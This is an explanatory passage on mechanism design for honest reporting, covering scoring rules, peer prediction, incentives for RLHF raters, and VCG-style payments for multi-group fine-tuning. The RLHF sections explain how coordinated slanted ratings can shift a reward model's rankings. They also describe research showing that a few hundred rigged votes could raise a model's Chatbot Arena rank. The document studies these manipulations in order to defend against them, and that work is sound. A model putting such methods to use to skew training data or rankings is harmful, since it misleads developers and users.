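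In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The experimenters then picked one model at random and offered access at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. Participants couldn't influence this price, so the rules rewarded honest bids. If Alice bids 5 dollars for one model and 2 for another, the 3-dollar difference measures how much she prefers the first, but not why she prefers it.

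In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants rated texts from several models and then had 15 dollars to bid for premium access to their favourite. The random price was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15 dollars. Even if the experimenters carried out every purchase, bidding 2 dollars above or below their true value would cost participants only 13 cents on average. The paper recommends treating the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

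A choice experiment can put a price on a single feature by varying it between otherwise similar products. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found that users would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep other people from seeing their conversations. They valued this privacy more when the task was sensitive.

Privacy mainly benefits the person paying for it. Alice may also care whether an assistant gives dangerous instructions to strangers, but her own subscription wouldn't change what it tells them, so she has little reason to include that concern in her bid.

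## How can honest answers be rewarded when nobody can check them?

In an auction, people have a reason to be honest because their answer decides what they buy. Reviewing a restaurant or grading an essay doesn't decide what the reviewer or grader buys, so an organiser who wants an honest answer has to pay for the answer itself. This is easiest when the answer is a forecast, because the organiser can later compare it with what happened.

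### Paying for forecasts

Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a painting will sell for more than 200 dollars next year. An organiser asks her for this probability, q, and promises to pay her q dollars if it does and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't. An honest answer of 80 percent would bring her 68 cents on average, but 100 percent would bring her 80 cents, so she would exaggerate.

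The quadratic scoring rule avoids this by deducting the square of the forecaster's error. It pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − q² dollars if it doesn't. If Alice's true belief is p, her average payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on her answer, and it is zero when q = p. She earns an average of 84 cents if she honestly answers 80 percent, 83 cents if she answers 70 percent, and 80 cents if she answers 100 percent.

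A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest answer is the only one that maximises the average score. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so someone who called an event impossible faces an unlimited penalty if it happens. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, point out that multiplying every payment by a positive number or adding a fixed amount leaves honesty the best choice.

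Robin Hanson's market scoring rule lets many people forecast the same event in turn. The organiser starts with a probability, and anyone can change it. Once the outcome is known, each person receives the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one they replaced. They can't affect the score of the one they replaced, so they do best to set the probability they believe.

For example, suppose the starting probability is 50 percent and the organiser multiplies all scores by 100 dollars:

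| Change | Payment if the painting sells for more than $200 | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice raises the probability from 50% to 80% | $21 | −$39 |
| Bob lowers it from 80% to 70% | −$5 | $15 |
| Total | $16 | −$24 |

The total depends only on the first and last probabilities, because the scores in between cancel out. The organiser therefore can't lose more than 25 dollars, however many people take part.

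This is a prediction market in which the current probability works as the price. Raising the probability from 50 to 51 percent gains 99 cents if the event happens and loses $1.01 if it doesn't, the same as buying two contracts for 50.5 cents each that each pay a dollar if the event happens. Someone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies can gain by buying until the price matches their belief. This assumes that they trade only once and have no other stake in the event or the price. Someone who plans to trade again might first push the price the wrong way to mislead the others.

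Scoring rules and prediction markets elicit beliefs, not preferences. If a contract on the council building a swimming pool trades at 80 cents, traders expect the council to build it, but they may not want the pool. Residents have the same reason to buy the contract at 70 cents whether or not they want it built.

### Do people report what they believe?

Under the quadratic rule, a cautious forecaster has a reason to move her answer towards 50 percent, because this makes her payment less uncertain. The binarized scoring rule tries to solve this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should then answer honestly, however cautious they are.

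Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on students in Pittsburgh. A random draw selected either a red or a blue urn. The experimenters told students the chance that the urn was red, such as eight in ten, and then asked them to report that chance. A student who answered q won 8 dollars with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. The researchers knew the right answer, as Cason and Plott did with their two-dollar card.

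The experimenters told everyone that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 students differed in what else they saw:

| What students saw | False answers | False answers when the chance of red wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Their chances of winning with each answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

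Clear information about the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false answers. The calculator seemed to help, but its overall effect was not statistically significant.

If the chance of red is 80 percent, answering 70 instead of 80 lowers a student's overall chance of winning only from 84 to 83 percent. If the urn turns out to be blue, it raises the chance of winning from 36 to 51 percent, which may appeal to someone who wants a decent chance with either urn. An answer of 50 percent guarantees a 75 percent chance whichever urn it is, and some students gave this as their reason for choosing it. When other students chose directly between such pairs of chances, without any question about beliefs, most also failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. The incentives therefore seem to have caused many of the errors.

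Hedging can't explain all the false answers, though. Another group saw their chances of winning only after each round, and their rate of false answers rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. Most of the additional false answers moved away from 50 percent.

Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Men's greater overconfidence helped explain the difference when participants saw no figures, but their answers showed no gap in confidence when they saw the figures.

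*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards 50 percent, but did not test new people. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews other experiments and concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honesty. Paying may still be better than not paying, since the 2022 article cites studies in which people reported beliefs more accurately when they were paid, and more accurately under proper rules than improper ones. The best approach may be to use a proper rule, tell people that honesty pays, and give the figures only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 students who saw no figures asked for them.

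### Why paying for agreement fails

No later event will show whether an essay was good, but an organiser can have two people grade it and then compare their grades. Economists call this peer prediction. The obvious method is to pay the graders when they agree.

Suppose Alice and Bob each read an essay and see it as good or bad. Each sees "good" with probability 0.8. If one sees "bad", the other sees "bad" with probability 0.4, because even a weak essay impresses some readers.

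If Alice sees "bad" and Bob is honest, saying "good" will match his answer 60 percent of the time, while saying "bad" will match it only 40 percent of the time. Paying Alice for agreement therefore gives her a reason to hide her opinion exactly when it is unusual.

The organiser can correct this if Alice and Bob grade several essays. Alice gains a point if her answer matches Bob's on the same essay and loses a point if it matches his answer on a different one. Bob says "good" about 80 percent of other essays, so saying "good" now carries a larger expected penalty:

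| Alice sees | Alice says | Chance of matching on the same essay | Chance of matching on a different essay | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Good | Good | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Good | Bad | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Alice now does best by answering honestly, whatever she sees. She also has a reason to read the essays, because reading them and answering honestly earns her an average of 0.08 points per essay, compared with zero for answering without reading.

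Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this kind of scoring in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), for tasks such as peer grading in online courses, where the organiser can't observe the truth or how hard people work. The organiser doesn't need to know the probabilities in the table, because answers about different essays show how often people would agree by chance. But the method assumes that the essays are alike before anyone reads them, and that seeing "bad" makes Alice think it more likely that Bob saw "bad" too. It also allows only two answers. Later versions allow more, but the organiser has to know or estimate which answers tend to occur together.

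### Scoring a single question

Miller and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that works with a single essay. The organiser uses Alice's answer to forecast Bob's and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. The organiser forecasts a 40 percent chance that Bob will say "bad" if Alice says "bad", and a 15 percent chance if she says "good". Under the quadratic rule, if she thinks the essay is bad, she earns 0.76 points on average by saying so and about 0.70 by lying. She doesn't have to calculate any probabilities herself.

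The organiser can encourage effort by making each point worth more. Alice averages 0.85 points if she reads the essay and answers honestly, and 0.8375 if she doesn't read it and answers "good", her best option in that case. If she values the effort of reading at 50 cents, a point has to be worth at least 40 dollars to make reading worthwhile.

To make the right forecasts, the organiser must know how often people see "good" and how strongly their opinions are related, and Alice must agree with those figures. Past ratings may provide these figures. If tastes differ systematically, for example between fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies, the organiser must allow for that too.

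The method can also fail if Alice knows something else about Bob. Suppose an economist on a grants panel thinks a proposal is poor but knows that the computer scientist grading it will love it. She may praise it, because that makes the organiser's forecast of his answer more accurate. Miller and colleagues suggest asking her separately how good the proposal looks from each discipline's point of view.

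Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is surprisingly common, meaning that more people give it than the group predicted. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's actual share and the geometric average of the predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

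Suppose many people grade the essay and Alice sees "bad". She expects 40 percent of the others to see "bad" too. Those who do will predict that 40 percent answer "bad", but those who see "good" will predict only 15 percent. She therefore expects the geometric average of the predictions to be about 22 percent, well below the 40 percent she expects to answer "bad". Because she expects "bad" to be surprisingly common and "good" surprisingly uncommon, she does best to say "bad".

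This reasoning works only if the group is large and its members start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be and update them in the same way. It doesn't require the truth to come out later. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on Hanson's blog, calls this a big advantage over prediction markets.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. One-third of the items were invented, so the researchers could detect false claims. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. This is encouraging, but recognising a name is simpler than judging an essay, and the test measured only one kind of false answer.

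### When nobody has to be informative

All these methods make honesty the best choice only if the other respondents are honest, so they are at most Bayesian incentive compatible and not strategyproof. They may also have equilibria in which the answers contain no information.

Under Miller and colleagues' method, graders can earn more if none of them reads the essay. Suppose they all say "good" regardless. Alice's answer leads the organiser to forecast an 85 percent chance that Bob will say "good", and he always does. She earns almost 0.98 points, compared with an average of 0.85 when everyone reads the essay and answers honestly.

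Subtracting agreement across different essays removes this temptation, because people who always say "good" match as often on different essays as on the same one and so score zero. But Alice and Bob could agree to say "good" about long essays and "bad" about short ones. If half the essays are long, they always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones. Each then averages 0.5 points, more than the 0.08 they would earn by reading the essays and reporting honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that all the tasks look alike beforehand, which rules out this strategy in theory, but real essays differ in length.

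Miller and colleagues suggest several defences against collusion. The organiser can wait until everyone has answered before randomly choosing whose answers to compare, look for suspicious patterns, and ask an outside expert to check them. With at least three graders, the organiser can also charge each grader for someone else's score, so that the payments add up to zero and the group as a whole can't profit from colluding. Some graders will then lose money even if they are honest, and may refuse to take part.

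### When people care about more than the average payment

Organisers often pay a bonus for scores above some threshold, and workers may lose their jobs if they score badly. In such cases a higher average score isn't necessarily better for the worker.

Suppose Alice grades two essays under the scheme that subtracts agreement across tasks, and the scheme uses each essay once to reward her and once to penalise her. If she is honest, her average score over the two essays is +1 about 11 percent of the time, −1 about 3 percent of the time, and otherwise zero. If she says "good" for both, her score is always zero. A worker who would be fired for a negative score may therefore prefer to say "good" without reading the essays.

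Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard. If the other person is honest, an honest answer must give Alice at least as high a chance as any other strategy of reaching every possible score t:

Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(other score ≥ t).

Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones, whether they are cautious, chasing a bonus or afraid of being fired. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing peer prediction method meets this standard without strong assumptions about how people's opinions are related.

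One solution, which Miller and colleagues had already suggested for cautious people, is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the two-essay example, scores of −1, 0 and +1 could become chances of 0, 50 and 100 percent. Alice would then win 54 percent of the time by being honest and 50 percent by always saying "good". But a single draw measures effort poorly. When the score is the share of 100 tasks on which two people agree, one draw is only a tenth as sensitive to effort, relative to random variation, as the score itself. Splitting the tasks into separate groups and holding a draw for each recovers some of that sensitivity.

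In Zhang and colleagues' other solution, enforced agreement, the organiser pays Alice for agreeing with Bob, with no prize draw, and decides in advance how many answers of each kind her report will contain. Suppose the target for ten essays is eight "good" and two "bad", and Alice sees exactly two bad ones. If she is honest, she agrees with Bob on 7.6 essays on average. If she says "good" every time, the organiser changes two of her answers at random to meet the target, and she agrees with him on only 6.8. Without those changes, always saying "good" would give her 8 agreements, and she would earn more than by being honest.

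Zhang and colleagues proved that enforced agreement meets their standard when there are two possible answers and opinions are positively related, but it can fail with three or more. In simulations based on real labels for chemical compounds, combining it with a threshold bonus was the cheapest way to encourage effort. However, the simulated workers always responded optimally, while the students in Danz and colleagues' study often didn't choose the best chance of winning even when they could see it. The stricter standard still assumes that the other person is honest, so it doesn't solve the problem of collusion. These difficulties matter wherever organisations pay for judgements they can't check, including people's labels for AI outputs.

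### Matters of taste

Peer prediction can sometimes work for questions about taste. *Collective Revelation* uses the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine. If Alice doesn't know which is more popular, her own liking for red is a reason to think that others like it too, so she should expect red to be more popular than an equally uncertain person who prefers white would. The Bayesian truth serum can use this difference in expectations to reward an honest answer.

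But suppose everyone already knows that 60 percent of people prefer red. Alice then learns nothing about Bob's taste from her own, so she expects him to say "red" with probability 0.6 whichever wine she likes. Her payment depends only on her answer and other people's answers, so a given answer pays the same on average whether it is true or false. If one answer pays more than the other, she should give it even if it is false. If both pay the same, she has no reason to choose the honest one. No payment rule based only on people's answers can avoid this problem.

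An organiser can still learn which wine Alice prefers by letting her answer decide which one she gets.

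## What do people who rate AI outputs gain by careless or slanted answers?

A person who chooses red wine over white gets to drink the red. People who rate an AI system's responses also influence its later responses, but the result affects everyone who uses the system, and the raters themselves may hardly notice it.

Companies collect such ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Procaccia (2026) calls the standard approach to aligning the most advanced AI models, meaning getting them to behave as people want. It has three stages:

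1. A rater sees a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better response.
2. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score.
3. The company trains the AI system to produce responses that score highly.

The reward model usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater picks the first is

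e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score responses that no rater has seen, so a bad rating can affect how the system answers many other prompts. Some companies skip the reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation.

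The VCG mechanism charges people for any loss they cause others. Raters face no such charge, so they have no financial reason to avoid slanting their answers.

Hired raters also usually earn a fixed amount per task, which gives them a reason to hurry. Suppose Alice earns 20 cents per comparison. She earns $6 an hour if she spends two minutes reading both responses, and $72 an hour if she picks one at random after ten seconds.

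### Spotting careless raters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater's care as the share of comparisons the rater properly considers, and assume the rater tosses a coin for the rest.

Suppose 90 percent of careful raters would prefer the first of two responses. If Alice considers only half her comparisons and picks at random in the rest, she picks the first response 70 percent of the time. If everyone did the same, the gap between the two scores would shrink from 2.2 points to 0.85. The better response would still come out ahead, but the company would need roughly four times as many comparisons to be equally sure. Other kinds of carelessness could do more harm. For example, if raters saved time by always picking the longer response, the reward model would learn to favour length.

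The obvious way to catch careless raters is to have an expert repeat some of their work. But two careful people may disagree about which response is better, so disagreeing with an expert isn't proof of carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest showing raters some comparisons twice and checking whether they give the same answer. Their formulas give the following rates of agreement, if a careful rater repeats an earlier answer 95 percent of the time:

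| Share of comparisons the rater considers | Agreement with expert when 70% of people prefer one response | Agreement with expert when 95% do | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 56.4% | 82.4% | 86.0% |

When opinions are split 70–30, the careful rater agrees with the expert only 1.6 percentage points more often than the less careful one, so it takes many checks to tell them apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many from four real sets of comparisons. For three sets, even an ideal inspector who knew what share of people preferred each response would have to check about 100 to 500 of a rater's answers. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that checked this many every week might as well pay the experts to do the rating. The fourth set needed far fewer checks because most of its comparisons had a clear answer.

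Repeating questions requires no experts, and in the researchers' calculations it often detected carelessness with fewer checks. But this method relies heavily on careless raters answering at random. A rater who always picks the longer response will give the same answer both times.

### Paying for care

A company that can measure how carefully raters work can pay them for their care. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two kinds of contract using a principal-agent model, in which an employer can't see how hard a worker tries and has to base pay on imperfect evidence. One contract pays a bonus to raters who pass a test, and the other pays raters in proportion to their average result on the checks.

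With n checks, the company does worse than it would if it could see the rater's effort directly. The shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall by a little over half under the bonus and by three-quarters under proportional pay.

The bonus does worse because raters adjust their effort to the test. As the test becomes more accurate, they can reduce their effort until their work is barely good enough to pass. At that level, luck still decides some of the bonuses, and raters who dislike risk want extra pay to compensate. If raters didn't mind risk, a single check would be enough.

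These results are theorems about how a rational rater would behave, and Liu, Wang and colleagues didn't test the contracts on people. A bonus also has the practical advantage of letting the company set a clear standard.

### Questions with known answers

Companies can also mix in golden questions, whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these need clear answers and should look like the other questions. A careful rater may fail a golden question if its answer is unclear, and a careless rater can pay attention to the golden questions alone if they stand out.

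The researchers found suitable questions by selecting the comparisons where a reward model's predictions were most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, the most confident tenth of predictions matched the recorded preferences over 90 percent of the time.

They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person compared nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the golden questions looked like the others. For the rest, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven questions:

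| Type of golden question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who got at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 45 people. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made people more careful, because everyone was offered it. The other seven questions had fairly clear answers too, so the results may not apply to comparisons where careful people disagree.

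Golden questions can't check raters' answers on matters of taste, where no answer is known to be right. A company could use peer prediction instead. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan take this approach in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, using a principal-agent model in which raters choose how hard to work and whether to be honest. They define three properties a good payment scheme should have, covering effort, honesty and what they call uninformed equilibria. They propose a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three, but they report no proof or experiment.

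### Ordinary users as raters

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses to their own question and asks which they prefer. Users often know more about the subject than a hired rater would, but they have no financial reason to answer carefully. The company also can't easily add golden questions or repeat earlier ones, because users decide what to ask.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes having users compare responses from two models, one better than the other. If careful users prefer the better model's response 74 percent of the time, each will pick it about 37 times in 50 comparisons, while someone who answers at random will pick it about 25 times. An algorithm can therefore estimate how attentive each user is from their choices alone, and the company can discard the least attentive users' answers.

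Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive answers and coin tosses supplied the careless ones. They then trained an AI model either on all the answers or on those of the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often its responses beat those of the original model:

| Source of prompts | Simulated users | Win rate using all answers | Win rate after filtering |
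|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% attentive, 20% mostly careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies gradually | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% attentive, 20% mostly careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies gradually | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in all four cases, even though it left less data to train on. But in two of them, the researchers kept exactly the same share of users as they had made attentive, and a real company wouldn't know that share. Filtering made no difference in another test where both responses came from the same model, because careful and careless users then pick each model equally often.

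The method may also mistake unusual tastes for carelessness. If Bob picks the better model's response 60 percent of the time, he may be paying full attention but have only a slight preference for it. Or he may strongly prefer it but answer at random four times out of five. We can't tell which from his choices, so Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that all careful users prefer the better model equally often. If this is wrong, filtering could remove honest people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem.

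### How a slanted answer can pay

Some raters may answer carefully but slant their answers to change how the AI system behaves. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed why this could work in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that when a company pools comparisons from people who disagree, the reward model ranks responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. The rule gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it.

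The result assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. It holds because the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data best when each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the responses that win most often must get the highest scores.

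Suppose five raters each judge every pair of three responses, A, B and C, once. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A.

| How the raters answer | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Two of A's three supporters pick C over B | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If all five raters answer honestly, B gets the highest score because they all prefer it to C, even though most raters prefer A to either alternative. The fitted scores imply that raters will pick B over A about 58 percent of the time, but they actually pick A over B 60 percent of the time.

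Two of A's supporters can change the result by claiming to prefer C to B. A then gets the highest score, although none of the answers about A has changed. If only one of them lied, A and B would tie. B's supporters can't lower A's score in the same way, because they already rank A last.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that the problem extends beyond the Borda count to other voting rules. Researchers have also criticised how RLHF combines honest answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that the Bradley–Terry model fails basic standards for combining preferences, and An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers may be using the Borda count without intending to. Others have looked for training methods that give raters less reason to slant their answers, including Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) in *Strategyproof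 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

People may be especially tempted to slant their answers when they care more than others do, because a simple comparison doesn't record how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which seriously harms the few students who need it. Those students might mark down even good responses that don't mention the grant, to make up for being outnumbered.

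Most raters probably have little to gain from slanting their answers. One person's comparisons are a tiny share of the total, and a hired rater may never use the finished system. A rater also has to guess which response is the main rival to their favourite, and could lose a bonus if they slant their answer to a golden question. Slanting is more likely to benefit a large group of users acting together, or a company that wants an AI system to recommend its products.

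### How much slanting happens?

Most of the available measurements concern carelessness. In the Prolific experiment, people who failed the disguised golden questions still got 81.1 percent of the other questions right. If all their errors came from coin-toss guesses, they properly considered about 62 percent of the questions, compared with 84 percent for those who passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite studies that found noise in over 20 percent of the answers in many datasets. But a noisy answer could be careless, slanted or an honest minority opinion, so this figure doesn't show how common slanting is.

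Quality checks aren't designed to catch slanting either. A determined rater can read everything, answer the golden questions correctly and give the same slanted answer whenever a question comes up again. To measure slanting directly, researchers would need to know what raters really prefer. They could set those preferences themselves, as in auction experiments, by paying raters according to how the finished AI model behaves. They could then see whether the raters misreport which responses suit them best.

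Public leaderboards offer a stronger motive, because a high position is good publicity for a model's developer. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two unnamed models, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn their votes into a ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested how easily dishonest votes could change this ranking. They added simulated votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones and found that a few hundred could raise a model's rank.

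Each model appears in only about 1 percent of votes on the site, so someone who slanted only those votes would have to vote a great many times to change the model's position. But the formula calculates all the scores together, so votes between two other models can also change its position, just as the false answers about B and C helped A.

Min and colleagues warned the site about the problem in 2024 and didn't cast any false votes on it. Their results show that a small number of dishonest votes could be enough, but they don't show that anyone has cast them. The site tries to detect bots and unusual voting patterns. The defences the researchers tested didn't fully solve the problem.

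Training data may be harder to rig when a company hires the raters and chooses the questions. The company has less control when it collects comparisons from ordinary users, who choose their own questions and may have a stake in the system's answers.

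## Which mechanisms make honest reports about AI behaviour the best choice?

A developer could charge raters for the harm that their slanted answers do to others, as the VCG mechanism does, or use a training method that slanted answers can't influence. If the truth comes out later, the developer could also give more influence to raters whose answers prove accurate.

### Charging groups for their effect on a model

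Suppose three hospitals are buying one AI assistant together and have to choose version X, Y or Z. The table shows what each version is worth to them, in thousands of dollars:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Hospital 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 15 | 8 |

The VCG mechanism chooses Y. Without Hospital 2, it would have chosen X, which is worth 11 to the others. Y is worth 9 to them, so Hospital 2 pays the difference of 2. Hospitals 1 and 3 pay nothing, because removing either one would not make the others better off.

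Hospital 1 would prefer X. If it claims that X is worth 20, X wins with a total of 21. But the other hospitals then get 1 instead of the 11 they could have had, so Hospital 1 pays the difference of 10. X is worth only 10 to Hospital 1, so it gains nothing, whereas it would have gained 4 by reporting honestly.

Training gives a developer far more than three options, because it can raise or lower the chance of every possible response. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extend the VCG mechanism to this case. They imagine a company that trains one model for several groups and shares the cost among them. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible responses. In one version of the rules the highest score is always 1, so a group can't gain influence by multiplying all its scores. The company then trains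 the model to maximise

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n·v_n − D,

where w_i is the size of group i, v_i is the average score that group gives the model's responses, and D is a penalty for moving away from the original model.

If the company doesn't charge for influence, honesty is rarely a group's best choice. Sun and colleagues proved that a group whose scores for the responses differ and are all above zero can always gain by understating its score for its least favourite response. If that score is already zero, some other lie will usually work.

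Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a formal or a casual response. Alice scores the formal one 1 and the casual one 0.5, and Bob does the reverse. With a standard penalty, the KL divergence, the trained model's probability of giving each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(total score). Both responses total 1.5, so each keeps its 50 percent chance. If Alice falsely reports a score of 0 for the casual response, the totals become 1.5 and 1, and the chance of a formal response rises to 62 percent.

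The payments treat the penalty as if it were one more participant's valuation. Without Alice, the company could have reached a higher figure for Bob's valuation minus the penalty, and she pays the difference. If one point is worth 100 dollars, her results are, to the nearest dollar:

| Alice's report | Chance of a formal response | Value of the model to Alice | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
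| Honest | 50% | $75 | $3 | $72 |
| Casual response is worth nothing | 62% | $81 | $12 | $69 |

The lie gets her a model worth 6 dollars more but costs her an extra 9 dollars.

Honesty is a best choice for every group, whatever the others report, for the same reason as under the ordinary VCG mechanism. Sun and colleagues proved, as Holmström did, that no essentially different payments would work, provided that small changes in the reports lead to small changes in the model. The method works because the training rule adds up the groups' valuations, so it doesn't apply to a rule that helps whichever group is worst off.

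A company can't measure scores perfectly during training, so honesty is only approximately the best choice. If every score it uses is within ε of the reported one, group i can gain at most 2·w_i·ε by lying about scores. For a group of 50 people and errors of up to 0.01, that limit is one point for the whole group, or 2 dollars per member at 100 dollars a point.

Calculating the payments also takes a lot of computing, because the company needs another training run for each group to work out which model it would have trained without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could look for the best alternative among versions it saved during the main run, but those versions depend on the group's own report, so honest reporting is no longer strictly guaranteed to be best. It could instead stop the extra runs early. Honest reporting would still be best, but the company may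 end up paying some groups.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one task, a group that wanted harmless responses shared an assistant with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the original text. To save computing time, they picked the best of a limited set of blended models instead of training a new model for every report.

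A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. But doing so raised its payment by more than the benefit, so honesty was best in every case Sun and colleagues tested. The test shows that the formula works on a real model's output. Reward models stood in for the groups, so the test doesn't show that people would understand why honesty is their best choice. Sun and colleagues describe the shared training service as a potential business.

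### Selling influence over what a model writes

Advertisers might also pay to influence an AI system's responses. Suppose a user asks for help planning a weekend in Rome, and an airline and a hotel both want the reply to mention them. Paul Duetting and colleagues proposed a mechanism for combining the preferences of such bidders. Its outcome is monotone in the bids. When a single number describes what winning is worth to a bidder, this property allows payments to be set so that honest bidding is the bidder's best choice.

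Sun and colleagues object that this doesn't deal with bidders who misreport which text they want. A hotel that would be content with one sentence might claim to want a whole paragraph, hoping for a compromise. Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken designed an advertising auction that addresses such misreports, again using the KL divergence as a penalty. The penalty may also help the user, since it keeps the reply close to what the model would have written without advertisers. Dubey and colleagues have developed auctions involving summaries written by a language model.

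All these auctions reward advertisers for being honest about what they want, but users, who may want no advertising at all, can't bid.

### Taking the median

A company that collects opinions from thousands of volunteers can't easily charge each of them, but it may not need payments if the question has a simple enough form.

Suppose five people rate, from 0 to 10, how freely an assistant should give medical advice. Their ideal points are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. If the company uses the mean, the result is 5.4. The person at 8 can raise it to 5.8 by reporting 10, so people have a reason to exaggerate.

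The median is 5, and it stays at 5 whether that person reports 8 or 10. They can move it only by reporting a number below 5, which would lower it and leave them worse off. The person at 5 already has their ideal. Rules of this kind, which Hervé Moulin studied in 1980, are strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction.

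Groups can't gain by lying together either. If the people at 8 and 9 both report 10, the median is still 5. To raise it, they would need help from someone at 5 or below, who would lose by helping.

The company can also add its own fixed ballots without giving anyone a reason to lie. If it wants to lean towards caution, it could add two ballots at 4. The seven ballots are then 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and the median is 4.

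The median works less well when a company has to decide several things at once. It could ask about length and level of detail separately and take the median of each, but a model may be unable to give very detailed answers that are also very short. The company then has to compromise between the two medians, and someone may get more detail by giving a false answer about length.

### Estimating what each rater wants

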